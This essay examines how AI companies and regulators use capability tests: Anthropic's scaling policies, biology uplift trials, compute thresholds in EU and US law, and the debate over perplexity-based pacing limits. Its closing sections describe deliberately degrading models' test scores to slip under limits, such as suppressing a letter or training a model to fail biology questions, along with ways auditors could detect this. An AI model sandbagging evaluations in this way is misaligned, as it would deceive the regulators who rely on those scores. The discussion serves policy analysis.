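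Anthropic has changed its approach most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy tied each level of ability to a set of safeguards, and that the company promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to release a model with existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. That May, Anthropic could not show this for Claude Opus 4 in biology, so it applied the stricter safeguards without having established that the model had crossed the threshold.

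Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and admitted that the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies on risk reports, with provisions for outside review. Anthropic gave biology as an example of the ambiguity. Its models passed most of the quick tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes didn't show that the risk was high.

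### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

Anthropic's difficulty is a general one, because a test that is good at ruling a danger out is often poor at ruling it in. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model could give dangerous help. They can give it an easy test of basic knowledge or a hard test of advanced skill. The likelihood ratio shows how far each result should move them, using invented pass rates:

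| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Belief in danger after a fail | Belief in danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 60% | 0.3% | 15% |
| Hard | 40% | 1% | 6% | 82% |

Failing the easy test is reassuring because a dangerous model would almost never fail it. Passing it is only weak evidence of danger, since most harmless models pass too. Passing the hard test is alarming, but failing it is only slightly reassuring because more than half of dangerous models would also fail.

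A low score is reassuring only if the evaluators got the model to show what it can do. Poor prompts can hide its abilities, and so can training that makes it refuse questions about biology. If such problems make 30 per cent of dangerous models fail the easy test, instead of 1 per cent, a fail lowers the estimated probability that a model is dangerous only to about 8 per cent. Yet METR found that only seven of the twelve companies' policies include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities.

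A test is hard in this sense if harmless models seldom pass it. People are projecting human difficulty onto models when they assume that any test specialists find hard will meet that condition.

### Written biology tests and a laboratory trial

The best-known written test of this kind is the *Virology Capabilities Test*, which Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. Its 322 questions cover how to troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Specialists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own areas. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent and did better than 94 per cent of the specialists.

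This might suggest that o3 could turn a novice into a competent laboratory worker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by the research organisation Active Site in February 2026, tested whether models of that period could do something like this. From June to August 2025, 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together stood in for a complex piece of work with viruses. The researchers registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned the novices to use either language models or only the internet. The investigators did not know who was in which group.

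Among the novices with models, 5.2 per cent completed the full workflow, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. The novices with models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet-only group. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that the models had not substantially increased completion of complex procedures but might have given a modest benefit.

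The trial is strong evidence that a model with a specialist-level score does not necessarily give people specialist-level help, but much weaker evidence that the models were safe. Only about nine people completed the workflow, too few to detect a moderate difference, and the range of the pooled estimate includes a more than doubled chance of success. The researchers also limit their conclusion to the models and users of mid-2025. Today's models are much stronger, and people have had more practice with them, so the same trial might now give a different result.

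*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, another trial from early 2026, tested novices on biology problems they could solve at a computer. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those without. So a model could help novices a great deal with written tasks, but the benefit seems to have shrunk when they also had to work with their hands. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* notes that access to laboratories and materials is a further barrier, though not an absolute one.

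### When weak evidence is enough to act on

Laboratory trials take months, and by the time one finishes, developers have usually released stronger models. BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* reports that OpenAI gave another reason for not waiting, saying it wasn't "acceptable to wait and see" whether a biological attack occurred before deciding on safeguards.

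This argument doesn't require a test score to be strong evidence. Let $p$ be the probability that a model is dangerous, $C_m$ the cost of missing a real danger and $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm. If the safeguards work, a company should apply them when

$$p\,C_m>(1-p)\,C_f,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C_f}{C_f+C_m}$$

If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act whenever the probability of danger is above about 1 per cent. With the invented figures in the table, it should apply safeguards after a pass on the easy test, and even after a fail on the hard one. Only a fail on the easy test would justify leaving them off. A company can therefore be sensible to act because it can't rule out a danger, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

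If missing a danger is only five times as bad as taking an unnecessary precaution, the company should act when the probability of danger is above about 17 per cent, and a pass on the easy test is no longer enough reason to act. Two people can therefore agree about what a written biology test shows and still disagree about whether to act on it.

False alarms have drawbacks. Strict safeguards may stop a model from helping a vaccine researcher, and if a company issues many warnings, people may ignore the one that matters. Once every new model passes the easy test, the company will treat every new model as dangerous, so the test no longer affects the decision. Treating them all as dangerous may well be right, but the company then needs other evidence, such as a laboratory trial, to know when it can relax its safeguards.

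### Benchmarks in European law

According to GovAI, the laws that drew on companies' safety rules include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including testing for dangers and reporting serious incidents. A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Under the Act, regulators should judge this with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The Act also presumes that a model has these capabilities if training it took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, although the developer may argue otherwise.

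The European Commission can also designate other models, and an annex to the Act lists the criteria it should consider. One is the model's results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how well it adapts to new tasks and how autonomously it can work. Others include its size, its training data, the computing power used and the number of users.

The annex doesn't name a benchmark or set a pass mark, so the Commission can replace a test that has become too easy, and developers have no single score to aim below. Developers also can't know in advance which results would lead to designation. Computing power is much easier to use as a trigger, because developers can estimate it before training begins, but it measures ability even less directly than a test score does.

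Computing power is also becoming a poorer guide. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that many planned laws assumed AI would get stronger mainly through more pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a recent disclosure that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some of the most advanced, with less than $10^{26}$ operations. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than that. If the disclosed figures count all the training that the law counts, most of the 2026 Claude models fall outside the definition.

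### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI's leaders have instead proposed limits based on how far AI exceeds human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call for AI companies to agree on these limits. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each one.

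Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of the proposal until someone specifies a limit and who will enforce it, but it is too harsh on the principle, since a limit that moves only when safeguards improve is still a limit.

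Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the yardstick, and called it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". It measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the word or part of a word that actually comes next at position $i$, then over $N$ positions

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{L}$$

$L$ is called the loss, and lower is better. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words each time.

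The idea came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict vast amounts of text. If so, perplexity measures something close to the source of a model's abilities, whereas an exam samples a few of those abilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that falling loss has accompanied progress in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Someone at METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thinks perplexity is a much better basis for limits than computing power alone, because much recent progress seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

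Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Developers measure loss after pretraining, so it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

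According to Faisal, Kaplan's evidence is a comparison of OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

If perplexity captured the ability that matters, models with the same loss should be about equally capable, but the first three models are not. A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored higher. In Messick's terms, this is construct under-representation, because perplexity leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds.

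In Kaplan's view, a model's loss usually shows the least it can do, but not the most. A very low loss can therefore show that a model is at least fairly capable. But regulators would want to know whether a model that stayed within a safety limit is weak enough to be safe, and a higher loss can't show that.

The capability index needs validating too. Epoch AI, which created it, warns that it overestimates some models because developers can train for particular benchmarks. Part of the 22-point rise from GPT-4o to o3 could come from training on tasks that resemble the tests. Such training is unlikely to explain the whole rise, but the comparison doesn't show how much it explains.

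Kaplan's objection is stronger against a limit on loss alone than against Pachocki's proposal for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki had also acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining. Kaplan supports sharing loss figures. He would combine a capability score taken after all training with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also have outside auditors work inside the companies.

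A limit on perplexity alone might still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as among the best such models overall, with an error range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the pace. Ivanov doubts that the figure would apply to them, especially if a cap left them no other way to improve their models.

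### What happens to a measure once rules depend on it

Ivanov's doubt is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. People usually state it as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." Perplexity has tracked ability so far among models whose developers wanted it as low as they could afford to make it. If a law capped ability by setting a minimum perplexity, a developer would want a capable model with a perplexity just high enough to be legal.

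A company could cheat by making its model score worse on purpose. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would give any Z in the test text a probability of zero, which would make its perplexity infinite. Unlike exam coaching, this trick makes the test-taker look less capable than it is. Auditors would easily catch it, and they could look for subtler versions by inspecting the training data or briefly retraining the model to bring out hidden abilities. Some cases would be hard to judge, though, because a company might have honest reasons for changing how it splits text into tokens or what it trains a model to predict.

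A company could also obey the rule and still defeat its purpose. Kaplan expects a cap to push developers towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be harder to make safe. A given perplexity would then correspond to more ability than it does today. Models built under the rule would be a new population for which measurement invariance fails, so researchers would have to validate the measure again for them.

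Companies would also keep discovering better training methods that the cap stopped them from fully using. AI abilities could jump if somebody stole those methods or a company broke the agreement. Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap, because even a temporary delay gives more time for safety work and companies could amend a poor first standard. They would prefer a cap that also restricted the build-up of unused methods.

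The written biology tests are open to the same pressure. A company could train a model to do badly on troubleshooting questions, which would lower the model's score whether or not it had become less useful to someone planning an attack. Gulliksen's check on coached pupils would work here in reverse. Evaluators could have novices use the model before and after such training, on harmless laboratory tasks that need the same skills, and see whether it helped them less after its score fell.
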